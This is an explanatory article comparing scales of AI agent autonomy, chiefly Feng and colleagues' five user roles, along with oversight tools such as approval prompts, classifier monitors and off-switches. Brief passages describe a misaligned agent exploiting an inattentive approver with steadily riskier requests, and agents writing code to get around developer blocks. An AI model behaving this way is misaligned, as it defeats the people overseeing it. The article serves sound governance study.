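# Levels of autonomy for AI agents defined by the user's role

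## AI agents, autonomy and scales of levels

An AI agent is software, built on one or more AI models, that takes actions in an environment through tools. It might buy groceries in a web browser, fix another program's code, or search a company's records and write up the results. Agents differ in how much they leave to their users. Some only suggest the next line of code, while others work for hours and deliver a finished product. A level of autonomy is a step on a scale that measures this difference.

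In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, University of Washington researchers Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) proposed five levels, each named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published the essay. They argue that a developer can deliberately choose an agent's level of autonomy, whatever its capabilities, and suggest that an outside body certify that level.

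### How an agent works through a task

Most current agents are built around a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. The model by itself only produces output, so to turn it into an agent, a developer writes a second program around it and gives the model a list of tools, such as a web search, a command line or a function that sends email. The list describes what each tool does and which inputs it needs.

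The work then proceeds in a loop. The surrounding program sends the model the user's request and the list of tools. The model chooses an action by writing a tool call, which *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) describes as a response that triggers a tool to run. The call contains the tool's name and its arguments, which are the inputs for that call. The program runs the tool, adds the result to the text so far and sends everything back to the model, which then chooses the next action. The loop ends when the model writes a final answer instead of another call, or when the program reaches a limit on time or cost.

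Suppose a user asks a coding agent to find out why a test fails and to fix it. The agent's first call runs the test and returns an error message that points to a line in a file. The second call opens the file, the third changes the line, and the fourth runs the test again. If the test still fails, the new error message goes back into the model and the agent tries something else. The agent takes at least four actions in response to one sentence from the user, and any of them could be wrong.

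A developer can let the user into this loop at several places. The surrounding program can pause before running a tool, show the user the proposed call and wait for a yes or no. It can pause only once, after the model has drafted a plan, or not at all. Developers can also train or instruct the model to stop and ask questions. What the user does will differ considerably between these designs, even if the tools and the task are the same.

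Researchers have not agreed on what makes a program an agent. Lassiter and Bent, who surveyed how the field tests agents, found no widely accepted definition, and the leading companies stress different properties. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic defines them as systems in which language models direct their own processes and tool use. Both definitions include some independence, so an agent that checks with its user at every step seems defective, or not an agent at all. Feng and colleagues leave independence out of their definition. They define an agent as a compound software system that includes at least one AI model, operates in an environment and takes actions there. They treat its degree of independence as a separate question and use their scale to rate it.

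### User, capability, agency and autonomy

Feng and colleagues define the user as the entity, human or AI, that makes the initial request for an agent's services. The definition includes AI because agents increasingly call on other agents. In their example, a person asks a chatbot a medical question, and the chatbot sends a request to a second agent with specialised medical knowledge. The person is the chatbot's user, and the chatbot is the medical agent's user. If the medical agent asks a clarifying question, the roles don't change, because it did not start the exchange.

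Under this definition, the user can be another program, so an agent can involve its user at every step without involving a human. Readers who learn that an agent "needs its user's approval" can therefore infer little about human oversight until they know who or what the user is.

Capability is how well an agent performs tasks, and developers usually measure it with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Agency is the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. Feng and colleagues recognize that some readers will deny that software has intentions, and they use "intention" loosely to mean whatever impetus leads to an action. An AI agent's agency depends mainly on what it can carry out, which is limited by its tools, so a developer who adds a tool increases the agent's agency.

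In this framework, autonomy is the extent to which the developer designed the agent to operate without user involvement, which can range from direct control to light supervision. Roboticists commonly use the word for the ability to run for a long time without a human operator, and Lassiter and Bent likewise treat autonomy as a capacity to operate without external guidance. Testing reveals such an ability, but the developer sets autonomy in this framework by constraining the model and the user interface. A very capable agent that must consult its user before each action therefore has low autonomy, while a mediocre agent can have high autonomy if its task is simple and well defined.

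Feng and colleagues describe two agents that show most clearly how agency differs from autonomy. The first has low agency because its only tool is a calculator, but it has high autonomy because it runs continuously in the background of an application, doing large volumes of calculations that no user looks at. The second has many tools but keeps asking its user for feedback to check its next steps, so it has higher agency and lower autonomy than the first.

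*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* distinguishes an agent's agency from its autonomy so that each can be governed separately. Using one term for both would hide the choice between limiting one and limiting the other. For example, a company worried about an agent deleting customer records can lower the agent's agency by removing the deletion tool, but it then loses that function. It can instead keep the tool and lower the agent's autonomy by requiring a person to confirm each deletion, which takes that person's time.

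In practice, an agent's autonomy is harder to separate from its capabilities. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that capabilities may influence autonomy, and it seems they must. An agent that often gets stuck will need frequent help from its user, whatever level of autonomy its developer intended. The definition works better for capable agents, because a developer can always make one stop and ask the user.

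### Why researchers began to grade agents

Scales that number the ways a person and a machine can divide work are older than AI agents. They come from human factors, the engineering study of how people work with machines. Human-factors engineers have long dealt with cockpits, control rooms and factory lines in which a machine takes over part of a job and a person keeps the rest. This changes the person's part. A pilot who has switched on the autopilot, for example, flies less and monitors more, and monitoring is a different skill with its own kinds of error. A level of automation is one step on such a scale. It lets designers state briefly who does what and compare one design with another, and it draws their attention to the work that remains for the person.

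Between 2023 and 2025, several groups proposed scales of this kind for AI agents, partly in response to agent products. Feng and colleagues point to OpenAI's Operator, which uses a web browser on the user's behalf; Cognition's Devin, a software-engineering agent; and Google's Deep Research, which searches for sources and writes a report. Companies and the press advertised autonomy as a new paradigm, but buyers had no common way to tell how autonomous a given product was.

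Accountability was a second worry. It is usually clear who acted when a person uses a program to do something harmful, but responsibility is harder to trace when the program has chosen a long series of actions by itself. Feng and colleagues also cite scholars who think that the harms of autonomous AI are harder to anticipate. These harms include scams and leaks of private information, which come quickly, and the loss of human skills, which builds up slowly. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for its own riskier models, already linked "low-level autonomous capabilities" with a significantly higher risk, and some researchers argued that nobody should build fully autonomous agents. A company that rejects that conclusion still needs a scale to say how far short of full autonomy it will stop.

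The third reason is the design of benchmarks. A typical benchmark gives an agent a task, leaves it to work alone and records whether it succeeded. The agent gets no credit for asking the user a sensible question, because no user is there to answer. Feng and colleagues think this partly explains why developers kept working on automating whole tasks despite the known risks. They offer no data for this conjecture about developers' motives. Their narrower criticism of the benchmarks still seems right, because a score for unaided completion doesn't measure how well an agent works with someone.

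Lassiter and Bent report a 2026 study by Shome and colleagues in which people who tried out agents were unsure what the agents could do and what their own role was. Some misjudged when they had to take over. Others hesitated to type a request because they could not tell how far the agent would go with it, which the researchers called "prompt gambling". An accurate published level would address that uncertainty.

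### How long the tasks have become

The best-known measure of what agents can do unaided is the 50% time horizon from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), who introduced the measure, timed people with relevant expertise on a collection of tasks and then gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A model with a ten-hour horizon may well finish such a task in less than ten hours.

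In March 2025 the longest horizon was about one hour. In METR's report of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the horizon for public models at up to 27 hours, more than three working days, on a new and harder set of tasks with checkable answers. They found that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows roughly tenfold in a year. METR (2026) had earlier given a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025.

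The trend is more certain than the 27-hour figure. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, notes that most of the human times in the new set are estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, allowed for errors in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while the horizons changed much more. If the human times are all too long or all too short by as much as individual people differ from one another, every horizon shifts by a factor of 2.3. Applied to the new figure, that would give a range from about 12 hours, which is still more than a day's work, to about 62 hours.

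Checkable tasks are also the ones models do best. METR's researchers asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models are improving on such tasks as well. Faisal reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar" on the design task, while every model from a year earlier had been clearly below it.

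Tests on ordinary office work support the same conclusion. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared task lengths extrapolated from METR's chart with figures OpenAI and Google have published for research tasks inside their own companies. At a success rate of 80%, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

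These findings affect how users can supervise agents. When a task took a person a few minutes, the user could check the result and redo it if it was bad. Checking several days' worth of work can be a large job, and a mistake in the first hour may have spoiled everything after it. A 50% horizon also means, by definition, that the agent fails about half the time on tasks of this length. The user could prevent some of those failures by answering a question at the right moment, and much of the work that calls for judgment still needs a person to judge it. But a user who must approve every tool call gains little by delegating the job. Somebody has to decide when the agent will stop for its user and what the user can do then, and under the definition of autonomy that Feng and colleagues use, that decision determines the agent's level.

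## The five user roles and the controls each one requires

Feng and colleagues use one example to explain all five levels. The agent uses a model that can operate a computer by looking at the screen, clicking and typing, about as well as the model behind OpenAI's Operator. It can navigate programs, browse the web, run code and write documents. The agent and its user share an ordinary computer with files, a browser and a command line. The user asks for help understanding how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

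The model, the tools, the computer and the request stay the same at every level, so the levels differ only in what the developer leaves to the user. Feng and colleagues offer the five versions as rough examples of possible designs and don't recommend them as the best ones.

They also list the controls that a developer must provide at each level, which are in the last column of the table. The other columns are based on their descriptions of the roles.

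| Level and user's role | Who plans | Who usually starts an exchange | What the user can change | Mandatory controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1, operator | User | User, though the agent may offer suggestions | Everything, since the user runs the work | Planning by the user; no action without the user's request or approval |
| L2, collaborator | User and agent | Either | The plan, the division of work and the agent's output, all directly | Transfer of control in both directions; a shared view of progress |
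| L3, consultant | Agent, with the user's comments | Mostly the agent | The plan and the output, by asking the agent for changes | Ways to give detailed feedback, beyond a yes or no |
| L4, approver | Agent | Agent, when it is stuck or needs permission | The conditions for approval, and the single decisions that reach the user | Approval requests for consequential actions; adjustable conditions for those requests |
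| L5, observer | Agent | Nobody, after the first request | Nothing, except by stopping the agent | Emergency off-switch |

The level names can be confusing because they describe the user's role. At L3, for example, the user is the consultant and the agent seeks advice. Feng and colleagues place OpenAI's product Operator at L2, not at the operator level.

### L1: the user as operator

At L1 the user runs the project and the agent helps on request. The task in the example is too large to do in one go, so the user breaks it into smaller ones, even if the agent could draft a good plan itself. When the user opens a search engine, the agent suggests queries about the use of generative AI in the United States. While reading reports, the user can click or press a keyboard shortcut to get a summary, or highlight a concept to have the agent look for literature on it. Later the user downloads datasets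 and opens a code editor to process and plot them, and the agent suggests code completions.

At this level, the agent may offer suggestions that nobody requested, but it may not carry them out until the operator accepts. It also leaves to the operator any decision that depends on preference or judgment, such as which of two data sources is more reliable. This restriction is hard to satisfy completely, because even summarizing a document involves choosing what matters in it. An agent that left out findings it considered weak, without telling the operator, would be making a decision that belongs to the operator. Feng and colleagues list reliably detecting such decisions as an open problem for L1.

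Their examples, as of June 2025, are Microsoft Copilot, ChatGPT Canvas (a workspace for writing and coding inside ChatGPT) and the research tool IdeaSynth. With IdeaSynth (Pu, Feng and colleagues, 2024), a researcher develops a rough idea into a research brief by laying out its parts as separate nodes, exploring variations of each and then combining them.

Feng and colleagues recommend L1 for people who are learning a skill, and for expert work where an agent's mistake would have serious consequences or someone is legally accountable for each decision. L1 offers less protection for confidential material, because the agent in the example follows the user from the browser to the code editor and needs to see what the user is doing in both. At every level of autonomy, a company that wants to keep documents from an agent has to restrict the agent's access to them.

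### L2: the user as collaborator

An agent moves from L1 to L2 when it works on tasks of its own while the user does something else. In the example, the agent now answers the request with a draft plan. The user edits the plan directly, by changing, deleting or adding steps, and then divides the work. The agent reads and summarises reports while the user works on the hypotheses and analyses the data. When the agent meets an article behind a paywall, it tells the user, who lets it skip the article. Both add their findings to a shared document, where the user can rewrite anything the agent has written. If the agent keeps repeating the same searches or invents references, the user can take over its task and finish it.

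The user and an L2 agent work in parallel, so both mandatory controls are necessary: a shared view of progress and a way to pass control in either direction. A user who takes over a half-finished task needs to see how far it has got, and the agent needs to be able to resume after the user has fixed something. An L2 agent handles longer and more complex work than an L1 agent, but it may be busy with its own task when the user wants it. The user and agent also communicate more at this level than at any other. If the user is another AI agent, the developer needs a protocol for these exchanges instead of a screen design.

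Two of the three systems that Feng and colleagues place here come from research. *Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) describes a document editor for scientists. An agent proposes a plan, and the researcher assigns each step to the agent or keeps it. Kevin Feng and Amy Zhang worked on both *Cocoa* and the essay on levels. The researcher can run the steps one at a time, correct the output (for instance, by adding a paper the agent missed) and run a step again. The plan can change once the first results are in. In a laboratory study with 16 researchers, Cocoa let participants steer the agent better than a chat interface did, and was about as easy to use. Seven researchers then used it in their own work for a week and valued being able to say explicitly who would do what.

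*Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024) introduces Co-Gym, a shared workspace for experiments. A person and an agent can each edit the work or send several messages in a row without waiting for a turn. People can notice changes on a screen, but a language model produces output only when a program calls it, so Co-Gym notifies the agent when the shared work changes, a message arrives, or nothing has happened for some time.

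The third system is OpenAI's Operator, which is harder to place and comes up again below.

The line between L1 and L2 is not always clear. An operator may ask an agent to carry out a specific subtask, which the agent then does alone, if only for a few seconds. Feng and colleagues assign long-term planning to the operator but don't specify where it ends and short-term planning begins. This hardly mattered when agents could manage only a few minutes' work. Today a user could plan an entire project alone and give the agent subtasks that would each take a skilled person a day. The user's control of the planning fits L1, but the agent's independent work fits L2. L2 seems the better label, because the user cannot follow a long subtask as closely as a suggested line of code.

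### L3: the user as consultant

At L3 the agent leads the planning and does most of the work, while the user contributes knowledge, preferences and general direction. In the example, the agent proposes a broad review of the literature, a closer reading of a few works, a set of research questions and a search for data to answer them. The user asks to see the questions before any search for data, and the agent produces a new plan without that last step. During the work the agent asks which areas of the literature deserve more attention and checks its references with the user. It collects its findings in a document the user can comment on. The user can also pause the agent, request changes to earlier work and have the agent repeat a step.

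The user loses direct control between L2 and L3. A collaborator (L2) who finds a bad paragraph rewrites it, whereas a consultant (L3) leaves a comment and waits for the agent to rewrite it. This is slower for a small correction, and the agent may misread the comment, but for a long report it spares the user most of the labour. Feng and colleagues write that at L3 there "may be no mechanism" for taking control, and that the user will not be able to edit the agent's output freely.

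They place Google's Gemini Deep Research here, along with two programming agents, Replit Agent and GitHub Copilot Agent. *Try Deep Research and our new experimental model in Gemini* (Citron, 2024) describes how Google's product worked at launch. It turned a question into a research plan, which the user could revise or approve. It then searched the web for a few minutes, using what it found to choose the next search, and wrote a report with links to its sources. The user could ask follow-up questions or request changes. *Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues) notes that Deep Research can write a new plan if the user comments on the first.

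But Deep Research fits the consultant role only loosely. Citron describes it consulting the user before the search and after the report, but not in between, whereas the agent in the example consults its user throughout. The difference is small when the work takes a few minutes, but if an agent worked for several days after one conversation about the plan, its user would have much less influence than the word "consultant" suggests.

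Collaborators have to learn what the agent does well before they can divide the work sensibly. At L3, the agent instead has to learn what its user knows and cares about, so that it asks questions the user can answer. Feng and colleagues suggest that such an agent may need a training period with its user before it becomes fully useful.

### L4: the user as approver

An L4 agent involves its user only when it cannot continue alone. It may have reached a dead end, or it may need a password or permission for an action with serious consequences. Agents at lower levels contact their users for these reasons too, but also to ask for help or advice.

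In the example, the user decides before the work starts which situations will require approval, such as when the agent reaches a login page. The agent then shows the user its plan without asking for approval and begins. It identifies the websites and databases that require a login, asks for the passwords and ignores any other article it cannot open. It chooses the datasets itself. It next asks the user for input when an analysis tool requires an access key. If the user has no key and doesn't want to get one, the agent changes the analysis to avoid using the tool. Before writing the report, it asks the user to confirm that a casual document in bullet points is acceptable. If the user refuses, it offers other formats.

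This question about the format shows how L4 differs from L3. An L3 agent might ask what the user wants from the report, while an L4 agent has already picked a format and asks the user to approve it. Offering alternatives after a refusal comes close to consultation, but the agent still writes the options. A user who wanted a table of studies with their sample sizes could refuse the bullet points and never be offered the table.

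Feng and colleagues recommend L4 for tasks with many small decisions, where a wrong one does little damage and asking about each would exhaust the user. They warn that an agent that stores passwords is a security risk, and that greater autonomy gives attackers more ways in. Their examples of L4 agents are SWE-agent, a research system that fixes software problems; Manus, a general-purpose agent; and Cognition's Devin.

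### L5: the user as observer

An L5 agent needs no user involvement after the first request and gives the user no way to intervene. When it meets an obstacle, it keeps trying or changes its approach to avoid it. The example agent plans the work, revises the plan as it reads, and takes notes in a document. It comes up with research questions, downloads data from government agencies and earlier economics papers, writes the analysis code, and draws the figures. After several rounds of rewriting, it delivers a finished report.

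An observer can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch. An approver can refuse one action and let the rest of the work continue, but an observer can only let the agent carry on or end the entire run, even after noticing in the log that it has chosen a poor dataset. After ending a run, the observer can start again with a better request, which gives them some influence over the final result but loses the work already done.

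The two examples are research systems. *Voyager* (2023) describes an agent that plays Minecraft. It sets its own sequence of goals, writes code to pursue them, and uses error messages and its own checks to judge whether it has succeeded. *The AI Scientist* (2024) presents a fully automated process that produces research papers from start to finish, for about $15 each, and then reviews them by the standards of a machine-learning conference.

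Feng and colleagues doubt that L5 is worth its risks in most cases. Small errors can accumulate when nobody corrects them. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, for example, has only about a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake. Feng and colleagues give two reasons to build L5 agents anyway. Some information may be too complex for users to follow, so their corrections would introduce errors that the agent would have avoided. An agent may also work in a closed environment, such as a simulation, where its actions cannot affect the outside world.

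Voyager fits the second reason well, since a bad decision in Minecraft harms nobody. The first reason depends on evidence about the task. Feng and colleagues suggest only that it may be possible to demonstrate such harm in some scenarios, and they cite no study that does. Shao and colleagues found mostly the opposite with 2024 models. Real users preferred the best collaborative agents' work to that of fully autonomous agents in 86% of comparisons for travel plans, 74% for data analysis and 66% for literature reviews.

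Their results with a simulated user were less favourable. An agent based on GPT-4o delivered a travel plan within the step limit in 87% of cases when working alone, but in only 75% with a partner. The finished travel plans were better with a partner, but the finished data analyses were worse. Poor communication was common with real users too, appearing in 65% of cases. These models are far weaker than current ones, so the figures are little evidence of whether a person would improve an agent's work today. But the effect of a partner can differ between tasks even with the same model, which is a reason to demand evidence for each task before removing the user.

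### Why an approval prompt does not fix the level

An L1 agent needs a request or an approval before every action, and an L4 agent needs approval before consequential ones, so the same prompt can appear at both levels. Suppose the agent in the example asks, "Download this dataset?" An operator (L1) who sees this prompt has already decided to look for data and knows why. An approver (L4) may see it after the agent has chosen the research question, the method and the dataset. To tell the two roles apart, one has to know who made the plan, what the agent did without asking, and whether the user can do anything besides answer yes or no.

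Operator is difficult to assign to a single level. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025), the user describes a task and the agent carries it out in its own browser. The agent should ask for approval before any significant action, such as placing an order or sending an email. It hands the browser to the user for passwords, payment details and CAPTCHAs. On particularly sensitive sites, such as email, it requires the user to watch closely. Most of this matches the description of L4. Feng and colleagues presumably chose L2 because the user can also take over the browser at any point, which L4 does not include. However, they list joint planning as a characteristic of L2, and OpenAI's announcement does not mention it.

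Feng and colleagues place Devin at L4 and cite its 2024 launch announcement, but a new version had been out for two months by their June 2025 cut-off. Cognition's *Devin 2.0* (2025) describes an agent that drafts a plan for the user to modify, lets the user steer, and opens its work in a code editor where the user can change it directly. Direct editing and steering are L2 controls. Cognition also presents close supervision and a hands-off approach as equally good ways to use the product, so one customer may be a collaborator while another is barely an approver.

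Both cases arise from an ambiguity in the scale. If autonomy means operating without user involvement, an agent's level should depend on what the user must do, but several of Feng and colleagues' boundaries depend on what the user can do. Operator's user must supply passwords and approve purchases, and can take over at any time. If OpenAI removed the takeover button, the agent would behave as before for everyone who never pressed it, but its level would rise from L2 to L4. A single level cannot always express both how much attention the agent will require and how much control the user has in an emergency, though both are useful for a buyer to know.

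One common design does not quite fit any of the five levels Feng and colleagues describe. Anthropic's *Permission modes*, part of the documentation for the coding agent Claude Code, describes a manual mode in which the agent stops for the user's approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. The user is not an operator, because the agent works out what to do next. But the user approves far more actions than an approver, who sees only the consequential ones. By Feng and colleagues' definition, the agent's autonomy is low.

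### How one product moves between levels

In Claude Code, a user can also fill three of the five roles within a few minutes, with the same model and the same task. The user switches between permission modes by pressing two keys in a terminal. One mode lets the agent edit files in the project folder without asking, but it must still ask before running most other commands. In plan mode, the agent explores the code and proposes changes but normally cannot edit the source until the user approves the plan. The user can reply with comments, as a consultant would, or open the plan in a text editor and rewrite it, as a collaborator would. When the user approves the plan, the session leaves plan mode and the user chooses whether to review each edit or let the agent continue with few interruptions.

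In auto mode, a second AI model, called a classifier, reviews actions in place of the user and blocks those that look dangerous or go beyond the request. The classifier is not a user in Feng and colleagues' sense because it did not make the initial request, so its approvals do not count as user involvement. A session in auto mode is therefore more autonomous than one in manual mode, even though the classifier checks the agent's actions. Auto mode also encourages the agent to continue without asking clarifying questions, which moves the session further from L3. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains that the product returns to manual approval after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in one session, so the level of autonomy can drop without the user deciding to lower it.

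The level can also vary between the steps of a single job. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) adapts the five levels for organisations that work under strict rules and assigns a level to each step. It defines a checkpoint as a fixed pause at which a person reviews the output, whatever its quality. Adding a checkpoint moves a step towards L4, and removing one moves it towards L5.

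One of Safin and Balta's cases is a public office that constantly receives letters, emails and receipts. An agent decides which department should get each item, writes a summary and sends it on. The designers considered having an expert confirm every decision before the agent sent an item on. As the sorting became more accurate, they left this step out of the final system. The agent now sends items by itself when its confidence is high and refers the doubtful ones to an expert. Safin and Balta rate the confident cases L5 and the doubtful ones L4.

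Under Feng and colleagues' original definitions, the whole system would be L4, because an agent that asks for help only when it is unsure closely matches their description of that level, and an L5 agent has no way to ask. The classifications differ because Safin and Balta changed the top level. Their observer "monitors and can intervene", while the observer in the original scale can only stop the agent. Two companies that both advertise an L5 agent could therefore mean different things, and a buyer would need to know which definition each used.

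A range of levels is more informative than a single level for a product that changes mode or a job with several steps. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gave ranges to many products, including L2 to L4 for OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, which absorbed Operator in July 2025. An autonomy certificate would use the top of the range, because it states the highest level at which an agent may run.

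### When to ask, and how to keep approval meaningful

Feng and colleagues end their discussion of each level with open questions for developers. For L3, the main one is when the agent should consult its user, since the timing can change both the user's answer and how useful it is. In the example, the user can say little about which data to collect before seeing the research questions, and a comment that arrives after the analysis may force the agent to redo most of it. Feng and colleagues suggest that the model could work out the right moment from the context. They also ask how the agent should handle a request that sets off a chain of further changes, such as a new research question that makes half the reading irrelevant.

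Safin and Balta distinguish checkpoints from escalation, in which the agent decides when to stop and ask. A checkpoint suits a step that always needs review. Anyone can later verify that the review took place, but people also spend time on cases that were never in doubt. Escalation saves that time and suits work where the difficult cases are hard to predict. However, it relies on the agent to recognise those cases, and an agent that is confident but wrong will not ask. Safin and Balta add that an agent that asks too often or too vaguely loses its users' trust. They recommend combining the two methods, with checkpoints at the highest-stakes steps and escalation for unusual cases elsewhere.

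At L4 the difficulty is keeping users from approving everything without reading it. Feng and colleagues call this rubber-stamping and expect it from users who have lost touch with the work. The worry is reasonable, since Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users approve 97% of prompts for single actions, though they reject 39% of plans. An approver in the original scheme sees the plan but has no say in it, and so can still decide on single actions, which users seem to approve with little scrutiny, but not on plans, which they seem to examine.

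The adjustable conditions that L4 requires could let users switch off trivial requests and save their attention for the rest, but users can also switch off too many. The takeover mode in Operator partly avoids careless approval because users have to type in payment details, not just click yes, although they may still do so without checking the order.

An L4 agent has to recognise which actions are consequential, and the user cannot list them all in advance. Deleting a file, for example, may be harmless in one folder and disastrous in another. Feng and colleagues also consider an agent whose goals conflict with the user's. Such an agent could take advantage of an inattentive approver by getting permission for a series of actions, each slightly riskier than the last. They ask how developers could detect and prevent this, but propose no method.

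For L5, they ask what monitoring tools the observer needs and how the off-switch should work. The off-switch is useful only if the observer notices trouble in time, and over several days the activity log may grow faster than anyone can read it. They also ask what should happen after someone presses the switch. An agent that stops halfway through moving a company's files between systems could leave both incomplete, and the observer cannot tell it to finish or undo the transfer.

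## Other scales for agents and what each one measures

Lassiter and Bent distinguish between autonomy scales that grade how much of a task the agent performs, those that grade the agent's role and those that grade the user's role. Two other scales from 2025 fit none of these groups. One grades how much control an AI model has over the program around it, and the other grades how much human involvement a task needs. Because these scales measure different things, an agent can correctly rank near the top of one and near the bottom of another.

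### The AI's role

The oldest of these scales comes from Google DeepMind and first appeared in 2023. *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2024) divides progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI) into stages. AGI is AI that can do a wide range of mental work about as well as people.

"Levels of AGI" rates a system's performance by comparing it with people. An emerging system is about as good as an unskilled person, or somewhat better. A competent system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an expert system the 90th and an exceptional system the 99th. A superhuman system outperforms everyone. The paper also classifies each system as narrow, if it does only clearly limited tasks, or general. A separate scale covers autonomy and names each level after the AI's role.

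| Level | The AI's role | Who does what | Performance that makes the role likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No AI | The human does everything | None |
| 1 | Tool | The human fully controls the task and automates mundane parts of it | Competent narrow AI |
| 2 | Consultant | The AI does substantial work, but only when a human calls on it | Expert narrow or emerging general AI |
| 3 | Collaborator | Human and AI coordinate goals and tasks as equals | Expert narrow or competent general AI |
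| 4 | Expert | The AI drives the interaction, and the human gives guidance and feedback or does subtasks | Expert general AI |
| 5 | Agent | The AI is fully autonomous | Exceptional or superhuman general AI |

The last column links autonomy to capability. Morris and colleagues argue that better performance "unlocks" a higher level of autonomy but doesn't oblige a designer to use it. They defend even Level 0, since people may want to work without AI to learn, take an exam or enjoy themselves. Usage data from coding agents are consistent with this. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, an Anthropic study reprinted by The Greek Courier in 2026, suggests that people give models less freedom than the models could handle.

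Morris and colleagues already treated autonomy as a choice within the limits of capability, so Feng and colleagues are a little unfair when they write that earlier frameworks connect powerful capabilities only with the higher levels of autonomy. But Feng and colleagues consider those limits much looser. Their calculator agent, which works all day without supervision, is highly autonomous but barely capable, whereas Morris and colleagues list no narrow system at their Level 5. The AI Scientist also fits Morris and colleagues' framework poorly, because it produced whole research papers without human help in 2024, when the leading models still ranked only as emerging.

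Morris and colleagues could answer that Level 5 requires more than running alone, because they expect a Level 5 system to act in line with people's wishes without continuous oversight and to know when to consult a human. A developer cannot produce such a system just by removing the approval prompts. In Feng and colleagues' scheme, an L5 agent has no way to consult anyone, so the top levels of the two scales describe different designs.

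Google later expanded on the capability half of the paper in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which proposes a taxonomy of the human cognitive abilities that an AGI should match.

### How much the system does alone

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, define autonomy as the capacity to act without external direction or control. They call whoever directs the system its principal, which is usually a person or a group but can be another AI system. They adapted their six levels from a scale for self-driving cars:

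- **A.0, no autonomy:** the system depends entirely on the principal and acts only as the principal dictates.
- **A.1, restricted autonomy:** the system automates a single task, and the principal directly oversees all others.
- **A.2, partial autonomy:** the system automates a range of tasks, but the principal must stay engaged and be ready to take control at any time.
- **A.3, intermediate autonomy:** the system performs most tasks independently but relies on the principal's input for critical decisions.
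- **A.4, high autonomy:** the system performs all tasks independently in certain circumstances, and the principal keeps oversight for when those circumstances don't hold.
- **A.5, full autonomy:** the system performs all tasks without oversight or control.

Most of these definitions combine what the system can do with what the principal must do. In a car the two are linked, because a driver can safely look away only if the car can handle the road. But a software agent can be very capable and still need permission for every command. It then has the abilities of a high level and the supervision of a low one, so its level is unclear under these definitions.

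Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade agents on autonomy and three other properties. These are the complexity of the goals an agent can pursue, its generality (how many kinds of task it can handle) and its efficacy (its power to affect its environment). The efficacy grade, from E.0 to E.5, depends on both how much the agent can change and where it operates. It may operate in a simulation, in a setting where it affects the world only through people, or in the physical world. An agent with small powers in the physical world gets the same grade, E.3, as one with complete control of a simulation. Efficacy overlaps with what Feng and colleagues call agency, since both depend heavily on an agent's tools.

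The combined ratings show that autonomy alone reveals little about risk. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give the same autonomy rating, A.3, to AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, and to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 language model from Anthropic, when it has tools such as a web browser. A regulator who looked only at autonomy would have to treat them alike. But AlphaGo can affect only a game and gets E.1 for efficacy, while Claude can operate a computer and gets E.3. Waymo's self-driving car scores higher than both, at A.4 and E.4, although it handles a much narrower range of tasks than Claude.

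### How far the model controls the program

The next scale grades software by what its AI model decides. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, presented it in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025). They adapted it from earlier work by Roucher and colleagues.

| Term | What the model decides | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about the course of the program, which only displays or uses the model's output | Everything the program does |
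| Router | Which of several prepared paths the program takes | How each function works |
| Tool call | Which tool to run, and with which inputs | What the functions do |
| Multi-step agent | Which step comes next, and whether to continue | Which functions exist |
| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | Nothing, by the definition of this level |

A programmer can often recognise these levels in an agent's source code, but their definitions hardly mention the user. For example, an agent that writes and runs a script belongs in the last row even if the surrounding program asks a person for permission first.

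Mitchell and colleagues use the scale to argue that nobody should build agents of the last kind. They collected statements about agents from research, industry surveys, case studies, marketing and news reports, and grouped the benefits and risks under 14 values. They then judged how these would change as people gave up more control. They expected both benefits and risks to grow for efficiency and assistance, and risks to grow for privacy, safety and security. They reached these judgments by reasoning and did not measure how often agents at each level cause harm.

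Mitchell and colleagues' argument against full autonomy depends on the risk of agents writing their own code. At the first four levels, developers control the code an agent can use, so they can, for example, block it from communicating with outsiders. An agent that writes its own code could create a function its developers didn't foresee, and perhaps use it to get around the block. Mitchell and colleagues found no clear benefit in full autonomy. They recommend that agents, including any future AGI, be only semi-autonomous, with people keeping some control. As a warning, they cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles and people discovered the error by comparing different warning systems.

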